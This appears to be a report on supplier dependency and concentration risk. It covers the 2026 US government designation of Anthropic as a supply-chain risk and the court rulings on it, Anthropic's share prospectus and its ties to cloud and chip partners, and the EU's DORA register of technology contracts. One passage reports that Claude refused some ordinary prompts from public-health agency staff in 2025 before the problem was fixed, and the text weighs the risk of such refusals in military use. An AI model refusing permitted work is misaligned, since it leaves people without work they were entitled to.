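At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company.

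Agencies that were not involved in the dispute complied within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury, the personnel office and the housing finance regulator also stopped using Claude. State Department staff received a message to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

Hegseth's ban on contractors could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, and they also sell Claude and rent computers to Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from its main sales channels and much of its computing power at once. One government order could have stopped all three companies from selling Claude, as one did with Fable in June. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this part of the ban.

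The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Within days, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Two laws and two rulings

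The Department used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about hidden flaws in equipment from a global supply chain. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions look similar, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference that decided the cases.

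| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, by two votes to one |
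| Claim of retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Accepted | Rejected |

In California, Lin had temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March. In August she ruled that an openly stated contract term is not sabotage, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

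The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation after weighing a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

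The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, but they conflict on retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

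The restrictions under section 4713 remain in force for now, so defence contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, however, that the ruling does not bar Claude from the federal government as a whole. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. For example, a firm that makes radar software may never have bought Claude, but one of its suppliers may have used it to write code. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contain work done with Claude.

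### A supplier that can refuse

The government's case does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. An army that plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that can withhold the tool or set conditions on its use is a weak point, even if its reasons are good. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument. The institute supported the government in the Washington case.

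There is some evidence for this concern. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that it had meant to obstruct anyone. But a refusal that only delays work in a laboratory could lead to deaths in a military operation.

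Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Amodei maintained that the company was not seeking a say in operations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he described the bans as limits on "high-level usage areas". Both men could have been describing the same proposal, since a ban with exceptions by telephone gives the supplier a say whenever somebody needs an exception, and a commander under missile attack could not wait for one.

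The government's technical argument was weaker. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that this was impossible. The government did not rebut that evidence and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. But the Department decides when to install each new version and tests it first. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. Whether a supplier can access or change a model after delivery is the kind of question found in an ordinary supplier questionnaire.

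The Department's own procedure might also have caught the mistake. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael made the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He argued that a reorganisation had moved the responsibility to his office. Even so, a company would not normally ask the person negotiating with a supplier to judge alone how dangerous that supplier is.

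The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can control Claude because they looked at different stages. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to shape, through training, what Claude will refuse, while Lin relied on the company's inability to step in after delivery. The remaining risk for the military is a refusal that its tests failed to uncover. This risk is real, since no set of test prompts covers every situation, but it also applies to other developers' models. It justifies keeping a second model ready but is a poor reason to ban contractors from using Claude.

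### A partner that cannot report

Anthropic had publicly promised that Claude would not take part in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous killing, but it could not check whether that promise was being kept. If the military had used Claude for either, Anthropic would have shared the blame, and it might have learned of the use from news reports.

Military secrecy explains much of this. A prompt that asks Claude to compare two landing sites reveals the operation, so the Department could not send prompts to Anthropic as some commercial customers do. Anthropic therefore had to trust others to follow its usage policy. Palantir had accepted the policy but, like any company in its position, would have had little reason to report its main client for breaking a supplier's rules.

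We do not know why the executive made the comment to the vendor, but asking the partner was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how Claude had been used. The government then cited the question as a sign of hostility, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by refusing to supply classified networks, or by accepting "all lawful uses" and leaving the limits to Congress and the courts. Accepting would have made the Department clearly responsible for the use. It would not have addressed Anthropic's other objection, that Claude might fail at the task, a risk the developer knows more about than anyone else.

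### The two arrangements compared

The table describes the joint board as Microsoft presented it in 2023 and the military arrangement before the orders of 27 February 2026.

| Question | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic and the Defense Department, through partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve a deployment? | The joint board reviews models above agreed thresholds; Microsoft then reviews its own products | The Department, after testing; Anthropic decides only whether to supply the model |
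| Who must be told? | Both companies, through the files prepared for the board | The Department receives information about the model; there is no known duty to tell Anthropic about particular uses |
| Who can check? | Both companies before release; mainly Microsoft once the model is in its products | The Department and its contractors |
| What happens on a breach? | No published penalty | Anthropic has its rights under the contract but cannot switch the model off |

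A joint board is good at catching problems that neither company would see alone. For example, OpenAI might know that a model gives confident medical advice, and Microsoft might know that many people will ask Bing about their symptoms, but the danger becomes clear only when someone combines the two facts. The board would not stop a partner that skipped the meeting, as Microsoft reportedly did in 2022, and it had no obvious role in monitoring what users did after a release.

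The military's testing would probably reveal whether a model often refused ordinary tasks. It should also have reassured the Department about sudden changes, because the military used the same copy it had tested. Anthropic could not learn from this testing whether anybody had broken the two bans, and the bans' effect would depend largely on whether the customer meant to keep its word.

Neither partnership had a good way to resolve a serious disagreement. Microsoft could go ahead without OpenAI. The Defense Department could have bought another model under its normal procurement powers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it chose a designation that also affected Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute, and the company estimated the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

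### Better approval and notice terms

For a commercial partnership like OpenAI and Microsoft's, the contract could define deployment as any use by people outside the two companies, even in a small trial. It could also require a release key from each company before the model runs on a public product, so that skipping the review is difficult as well as forbidden. This would delay some launches, and emergency fixes would need a faster route. The contract should also name a director at each company who is told about every exception, so that directors do not rely on the chief executive to learn of a breach.

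A military contract could settle exceptions in advance. The two sides might agree in peacetime that the ban on autonomous killing does not cover defending a ship against incoming missiles, and list a few similar cases, so that nobody needs to call the supplier during an attack. The list would not cover everything, so the contract would also have to state who decides in other cases. If the Department decides, Anthropic's ban becomes weaker but more accurately reflects what the company could enforce.

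Claude Gov's risk scores could help check compliance with the two bans without leaving the secure network. An official who does not run the operations, such as the Department's inspector general, could sample the highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic twice a year whether any had fallen under the bans. Anthropic would learn nothing about individual missions. The Department might still object that a "yes" would expose a secret programme, and Anthropic would have to trust an inspector who works for its customer. This check would be weaker than the one Anthropic has over its direct customers, but much better than waiting for a leak to reveal a violation.

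Finally, either side should be able to leave without punishing the other. Anthropic and the Department both accepted that replacing Claude would take months, and a clause written in 2025 could have set the length of the handover and the help Anthropic owed. Such a clause cannot bind a president who wants to punish a supplier as a warning to others, but it would give the Department a workable alternative to a designation. It would also make a designation harder to justify, since both laws require officials to consider less intrusive measures first.

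## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus as a single risk profile

Before Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, outsiders learned about most of its dependencies from court records, status pages and other companies' announcements. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as a US company must do before its first public share sale. The filing is probably the fullest list of exposures that any AI developer has published, which makes it a good test of whether one document can serve as a consolidated risk profile.

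### What the form must disclose

The main part of the form is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. SEC rules require it to include "risk factors", the *material* reasons why the shares are a risky purchase. A reason is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Each risk needs its own heading, and the rules discourage warnings that would fit any company. Elsewhere in the form, the company must describe its future cash needs and its dealings with major shareholders, and attach the contracts on which its business substantially depends.

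SEC staff comment on draft prospectuses, and companies often revise them in response. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in all versions, including the public one. Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November and amended the document again on 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

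The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### Amazon and Google in several roles

Amazon and Google brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated from a confidential draft that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million of the 2025 amount in fees, or some 16 cents per dollar.

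Google, Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic's computers and own part of the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives most of the figures below. The Google commitment is the newer figure, from 2 November, in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Role | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | About $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more on conditions; a stake of roughly 9%, plus notes that could convert into another 11% | About $23 billion invested and $20 billion more tied to performance targets; a stake of at least 6.6% |
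| Compute supplier | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by 2036 | Anthropic must spend about $121.3 billion, mostly by 2033 |
| Sales channel | Sells Claude and keeps a fee | Sells Claude and keeps a fee |
| Bill collector | Collects from customers who buy through it | Collects from customers who buy through it |
| Competitor | Sells its own AI models | Sells Gemini |

Microsoft has joined Google and Amazon as a supplier and a sales channel. According to the blog thezvi, The Wall Street Journal saw a draft of the prospectus in October that put Anthropic's minimum commitments at $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Google's figure rose to $114.5 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion in the public filing, and Google's rose again a week later.

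Anthropic's reliance on these channels is still growing. The three clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Its fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from the same months of 2025. If all of that increase had gone to the clouds, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of their sales, twice the 2025 rate. Some of it went to other partners, but an investor would still want to know whether the clouds' terms have become less favorable to Anthropic.

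Anthropic's revenue became less concentrated among individual customers in 2026, but almost half of it still passed through three companies. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, while McEachran reports that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The customer figures don't reflect the reliance on those three companies because Anthropic contracts directly with the businesses that buy through a cloud, so a hundred companies buying through Amazon count as a hundred customers.

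### If the relationship with Amazon soured

Giving each risk its own heading can split one relationship into several entries. A reader might find Amazon under competition, compute supply, sales partners and major shareholders, and take these for four separate problems. Anthropic connects them in places, describing cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warning that relying on a few companies could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute. It does not estimate what a falling-out with one of them would cost.

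If Amazon decided in 2027 to promote its own models over Claude, Anthropic's sales would suffer first. Assuming half of Anthropic's cloud business goes through Amazon, those sales make up about 24% of revenue, or $4.1 billion a quarter at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Losing a third of them would reduce revenue by about $1.4 billion a quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter to September, and although it would save some fees and computing costs, that loss would probably still grow.

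Amazon's other roles would add to the damage from a dispute. Cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a dispute could delay cash it has already earned. Amazon could decline to sell Anthropic more computing capacity than the contract requires, and Anthropic has usually been short of it. The conditions on the remaining $15 billion of investment might become harder to meet. Amazon would also compete with some knowledge of Anthropic's prices, since Anthropic warns that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

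Anthropic would still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side fails to correct a serious breach. These terms protect Anthropic from being cut off suddenly, but they also prevent it from leaving. Anthropic writes that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

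If four problems each had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, all four would happen in the same year about once in 160,000 years. If a single quarrel with the same 5% chance would cause all four, they would happen together about once in 20 years. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but a company needs far more cash in reserve if the problems share a cause.

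A deliberate quarrel looks unlikely, because Amazon would hurt itself. A 9% stake would be worth $135 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic is seeking, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $13.5 billion on paper. Anthropic could also steer customers towards its own service or Google. But Anthropic reports that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny, and a competition authority could order changes to the stake, the sales agreement and the computing contract at the same time, whatever Amazon wanted.

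### What the totals count

While the table of obligations was blank, journalists and analysts calculated their own totals for Anthropic's commitments. These totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because the contracts were still growing and each total covers a different set of them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two of the totals. Others come from the press reports already named, from Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026), and from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's own final figure appears in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

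| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Reuters, from a confidential draft | Long-term commitments by early 2026, for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity |
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | Cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| $518 billion | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade; about 80% is non-cancellable or due regardless of use |
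| $542 billion to $567 billion | Fortune, cited by Infobae | Commitments for computing and future infrastructure |
| $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts, chips through Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware | Its own sum of contracts for AI chips |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, cited by IBTimes UK | Firm commitments and possible spending, on different terms |
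| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, although the table in the amended prospectus includes only about $320 billion of it. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed price. Including those payments would bring it above $1 trillion.

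On the other hand, Anthropic may never pay some of what it did count. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that can be ended, or that depend on a supplier first finding money, buildings or permits. The remaining $682 billion or so looks firm. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional part falls due by September 2027.

That small figure suggests that Anthropic counted most of its SpaceX lease as firm. The lease will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, so payments would reach $4.3 billion in six weeks. Yet either side can end the lease in 2027, and if one gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay roughly $20 billion from December onwards, a small part of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

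For a business that relies on Claude, the payments due soon matter more than the total. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The bills are mostly fixed, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. As a cushion, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised about $81 billion more from the share sale.

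### What SpaceX's filing revealed about Anthropic

SpaceX went public first, so its prospectus disclosed the terms of the Colossus lease five months before Anthropic's did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (20 May 2026) reported from that filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. But either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, a competitor, could take back Claude's new computers in three months.

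SpaceX did not publish the contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX justified this to the SEC by pointing to the 90-day exit. Anthropic's prospectus later showed that the two companies had signed new agreements and amendments between May and October, that the monthly price had risen two and a half times, and that neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March on the other. SpaceX's May filing was accurate when it was made but out of date by the autumn.

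The dependence is mutual. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its amended filing that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter, but did not name the seller. The matching figures support Bloomberg's report. They also show that readers can identify a partner by comparing two companies' documents, even when neither company names the other.

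The lease may end before its replacement is ready. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX's notice period opens about nine months before payment is due for nearly all of the conditional capacity. In November an unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting suggested the lease would not run beyond mid-2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae. Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation.

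In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) also compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. It counted 18 relationships, treating Google's shareholding and its cloud contract as two. In four of them, both Anthropic and the partner named the relationship.

| Who names the relationship | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
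| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | |

Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name the company. The omission may be lawful. The sum is only about 1.3% of Anthropic's total commitments, so it can be material to Akamai's shareholders without being material to Anthropic's. But because of the omission, nobody can draw a full dependency graph from the prospectus alone.

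Amazon and Anthropic also report values for the same Anthropic notes that differ by $15.7 billion. Accounting rules could allow both figures, but a reader would get a different answer from each company about how much Amazon had at stake.

### Money that comes back to its source

*Circular finance* means that a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. When Anthropic's value rises, Amazon books a profit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon's holdings gained $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because of Anthropic. Anthropic books the rise in the value of its convertible notes as a loss. Such charges made up $72 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026.

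The chipmaker Broadcom has a similar arrangement. Anthropic has agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from it and pays some of the rent with notes worth $42 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash, so at 9%, a debt of $1 billion grows to about $1.54 billion in five years.

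This arrangement can make sense for each company, because the supplier gets a large customer and the customer gets computers before it can afford them. But the parties may all weaken together. In a new risk factor in the November amendment, Anthropic warns that some of its compute providers "depend on third-party financing or credit support to acquire chips and develop capacity". For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building.

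A loss of confidence among lenders could therefore reinforce itself. Lambda might be unable to borrow, in which case Anthropic would get fewer computers than planned and sell less. By Rijo's account, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so weaker sales could also reduce that funding. Anthropic would then look like a riskier customer, and the next cloud company would pay more to borrow against a contract with it. The prospectus could list each step as a separate risk, but readers would have to connect the entries to see the loop.

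The Bank of England has made a related warning about the whole industry, not Anthropic in particular. It says borrowing for AI ties companies and their lenders closely together, so trouble in one place can spread to others. A regulator can see connections that no prospectus shows, such as one bank lending to Lambda, Broadcom and a data-centre builder when all three expect the same developer to pay them.

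Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which disclosed the agreement in June, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Before counting Google and SpaceX as independent suppliers, Anthropic would need to check whether any of the capacity it buys from Google comes from SpaceX.

### What a document for investors leaves out

The risk factors run to about 94 pages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and give no probabilities. They describe what "may" or "could" happen, so a reader cannot tell whether a chip shortage is more likely than political opposition to data centres. A risk register would also name an owner and a response for each risk.

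Lawyers have good reasons for this vagueness. US law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but not statements made in a first public share sale. If Anthropic had estimated a 5% chance of losing a major supplier and then lost one, the estimate might have become evidence against it. A longer list of warnings without dates or rankings is safer for the company but less useful for deciding what to fix first.

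The materiality test also favours large sums of money. LiteLLM was a free program, but a breach of it helped expose several developers through Mercor. A supplier like that may cost too little to get its own heading in the prospectus, even if it could do a lot of damage.

The prospectus presents harm to outsiders mainly as a cost to the company. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Investors can see from this how much income might disappear if Anthropic cut those customers off, but potential victims would want to know what the customers did, how many of them Anthropic caught and how long it took. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure, which threatens the value of its shares and means that there may not be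 enough money to compensate victims.

Anthropic writes in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times. thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. That criticism is fair if the prospectus is meant to inform the public, but investors mainly need to know that an existential catastrophe would make their shares worthless.

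### Liability for omissions

The best argument for treating a prospectus as a risk profile is that omissions can be expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price, which for Anthropic comes to about $81 billion in all.

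Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated properly. Each of the twenty-two banks that underwrote Anthropic's offering therefore had its own reason to ask for the contracts and question the list. A customer who sends a supplier a questionnaire rarely gets that much access, and the supplier seldom faces as large a penalty for careless answers.

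The amendments suggest that the pressure works. Anthropic updated its commitment to Google within a week, filled in a table it had left blank for five months and added the warning about its suppliers' lenders. On 2 November it also disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which many companies would prefer to keep private. Some of these changes may reflect new contracts and finished accounts, and the SEC's comments may have prompted others. In either case, the public got the information sooner than it would have from a voluntary report.

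Liability perversely rewards a company for mentioning everything and explaining little. The SEC could counter that with a small new rule requiring a table of each partner that fills more than one important role, the money flowing in each direction, and the notice either side must give. Anthropic could have completed it for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX from contracts its lawyers had already read. The partners might object that the table would reveal their terms to rivals, but SpaceX's prospectus had already published the price and exit clause of the Colossus lease by May.

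## The European Union's register of technology contracts in finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires about 20 kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset services, to list their technology contracts in one fixed format. Financial supervisors combine the lists to find suppliers that many firms depend on. This is more systematic than checking Anthropic's prospectus against its partners' filings, which has to be done by hand. Most of the relationships in those documents appear on only one side.

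Under DORA, each financial firm reports what it can see to a supervisor, who can combine the reports without showing them to the firm's competitors. This is a working legal remedy for the problem that each firm sees only part of the risks it shares with others. DORA does not regulate AI developers as such, although the cloud providers it covers also host AI models.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, argues that an overview of how firms use technology providers is the only way to detect such connections. Asking the providers instead would mean contacting far fewer companies, but a cloud company that hosts a payments program may not know which banks use the program or what would happen to them if it stopped.

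### What each firm records

The register required by Article 28 of DORA covers every contract for information and communication technology (ICT) services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* sets its format, which consists of 15 tables linked by four keys: the contract's reference number, the code of the firm or provider, the function the service supports, and the type of service.

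Supervisors can compare the lists because most providers have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that belongs to one company worldwide. It doesn't matter if one bank writes "Amazon" and another "AWS". Companies based in the EU may use a European identifier instead. Each firm also records the code of each provider's ultimate parent company, so supervisors can connect subsidiaries in different countries.

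The firm then states which of its functions the service supports and whether that function is "critical or important", meaning that its failure would seriously damage the firm or interrupt its services. For critical functions, the firm also rates its reliance on the service on a four-step scale and how hard the provider would be to replace on another, from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". For these functions it also records whether it has an exit plan and the date of the provider's last audit, entering 31 December 9999 if there has been none. Only audits by the firm, a group of the provider's customers or an auditor the firm appoints count, so the provider's own certificate, such as a SOC 2 report, does not.

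Finally, the firm lists the chain of subcontractors behind each critical service. The direct provider has rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's row includes the code of the company it supplies.

### Three banks and one cloud

Suppose the EU had only 25 banks, with total assets of €1,000 billion. Three of them buy software from different companies. Alder uses Larkpay for card payments, Birch uses Finchguard to detect fraud, and Cedar uses Owldesk to answer customers' messages. All three software companies rent their computers from Northcloud. If the banks consider these functions critical, their registers contain the following rows, with shortened codes.

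| Filed by | Contract | Provider | Code | Rank | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A-17 | Larkpay | L201 | 1 | |
| Alder | A-17 | Northcloud | L900 | 2 | L201 |
| Birch | B-04 | Finchguard | L305 | 1 | |
| Birch | B-04 | Northcloud | L900 | 2 | L305 |
| Cedar | C-88 | Owldesk | L412 | 1 | |
| Cedar | C-88 | Northcloud | L900 | 2 | L412 |

Alder can see from its own rows that Larkpay relies on Northcloud, but it can't see the rows for Birch and Cedar. Northcloud knows that it hosts three software companies, but perhaps not which banks they serve. The supervisor puts the six rows in one table, sorts them by code and counts the different banks listed for each code. It already knows the size of the banks' assets, which in this example are €60 billion for Alder, €30 billion for Birch and €25 billion for Cedar.

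| Provider | Banks that buy from it directly | Banks that depend on it at any rank | Share of all banks | Share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkpay | 1 | 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Finchguard | 1 | 1 | 4% | 3% |
| Owldesk | 1 | 1 | 4% | 2.5% |
| Northcloud | 0 | 3 | 12% | 11.5% |

Northcloud is the only company in the table whose failure would affect all three banks, but a count of direct suppliers would have left it out because none of the banks has a contract with it.

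The join is easy to break. If Birch mistypes Northcloud's code, the supervisor sees two cloud providers, one serving two banks and the other serving one. If Cedar decides that answering messages is not critical, it does not have to list Northcloud, whose recorded share would then fall to 8% of banks and 9% of assets.

The replaceability ratings also need care, because a bank usually rates its direct supplier and not the cloud provider that supplier relies on. Alder might truthfully call Larkpay easy to replace because its rival Wrenpay offers the same service. But if Wrenpay also runs on Northcloud, switching would not help Alder during a Northcloud failure. Alder may name Wrenpay as its alternative, but it doesn't have to list Wrenpay's subcontractors.

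### From the joined file to a critical provider

The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which providers are critical. They apply numerical tests from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024), which covers subcontractors as well as direct suppliers.

A provider must support critical functions at no less than 10% of the firms in at least one category, such as banks, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. Northcloud would pass, with 12% of the firms and 11.5% of the assets. Important institutions must also use the provider. For banks, one of global importance is enough, or three that are important to the EU or to a single country. A similar test applies to other firms. At least 10% of the firms in a category must also have no alternative provider with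 enough capacity, or find it very difficult to move to one.

For each provider that passes, the authorities then consider how much damage a failure would do, how far the affected institutions depend on one another, and whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as other providers. The provider has six weeks to respond to their assessment.

After designation, one of the three authorities becomes the provider's Lead Overseer. It assesses, for example, data-centre security, incident reporting and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* explains that the overseer can inspect the provider and demand a plan to fix problems. If serious problems persist, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the provider.

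The provider must tell its financial customers about the designation, but the banks do not learn which of their rivals use the same provider. DORA also requires a bank to consider, before it signs a contract for a critical function, whether the contract would increase its reliance on one provider or on closely connected providers. Alder can assess its own reliance, but only the supervisor can assess how much the sector as a whole relies on them.

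### The trial run and the first filings

The authorities tested the method in 2024 with about 1,000 volunteer firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 automatic checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. A register with four errors is nearly complete for the firm's own use, but one of those errors might be in the code that links it to other firms' registers.

When the EU authorities asked for the first compulsory registers by 30 April 2025, the Commission had not yet adopted the templates, according to Linklaters' *ESAs set timetable for DORA register*. The Commission published the final format on 2 December 2024, less than seven weeks before DORA began to apply. Firms now file every year with their national supervisor, which passes the registers to the EU authorities, according to *Register of Information*, a guide from the Dutch markets regulator AFM.

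About 19,000 firms fall under DORA, judging by the authorities' incident statistics for 2025. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* summarises those statistics as 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm. The number of usable registers was probably lower than the number of firms. Failures at outside providers caused about 29% of the incidents, or nearly 1,000, which supports the decision to look beyond the firms themselves.

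The authorities published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025, after a process that began with the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list has 19 companies:

- the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, together with Oracle, IBM and SAP;
- the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion;
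- the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange;
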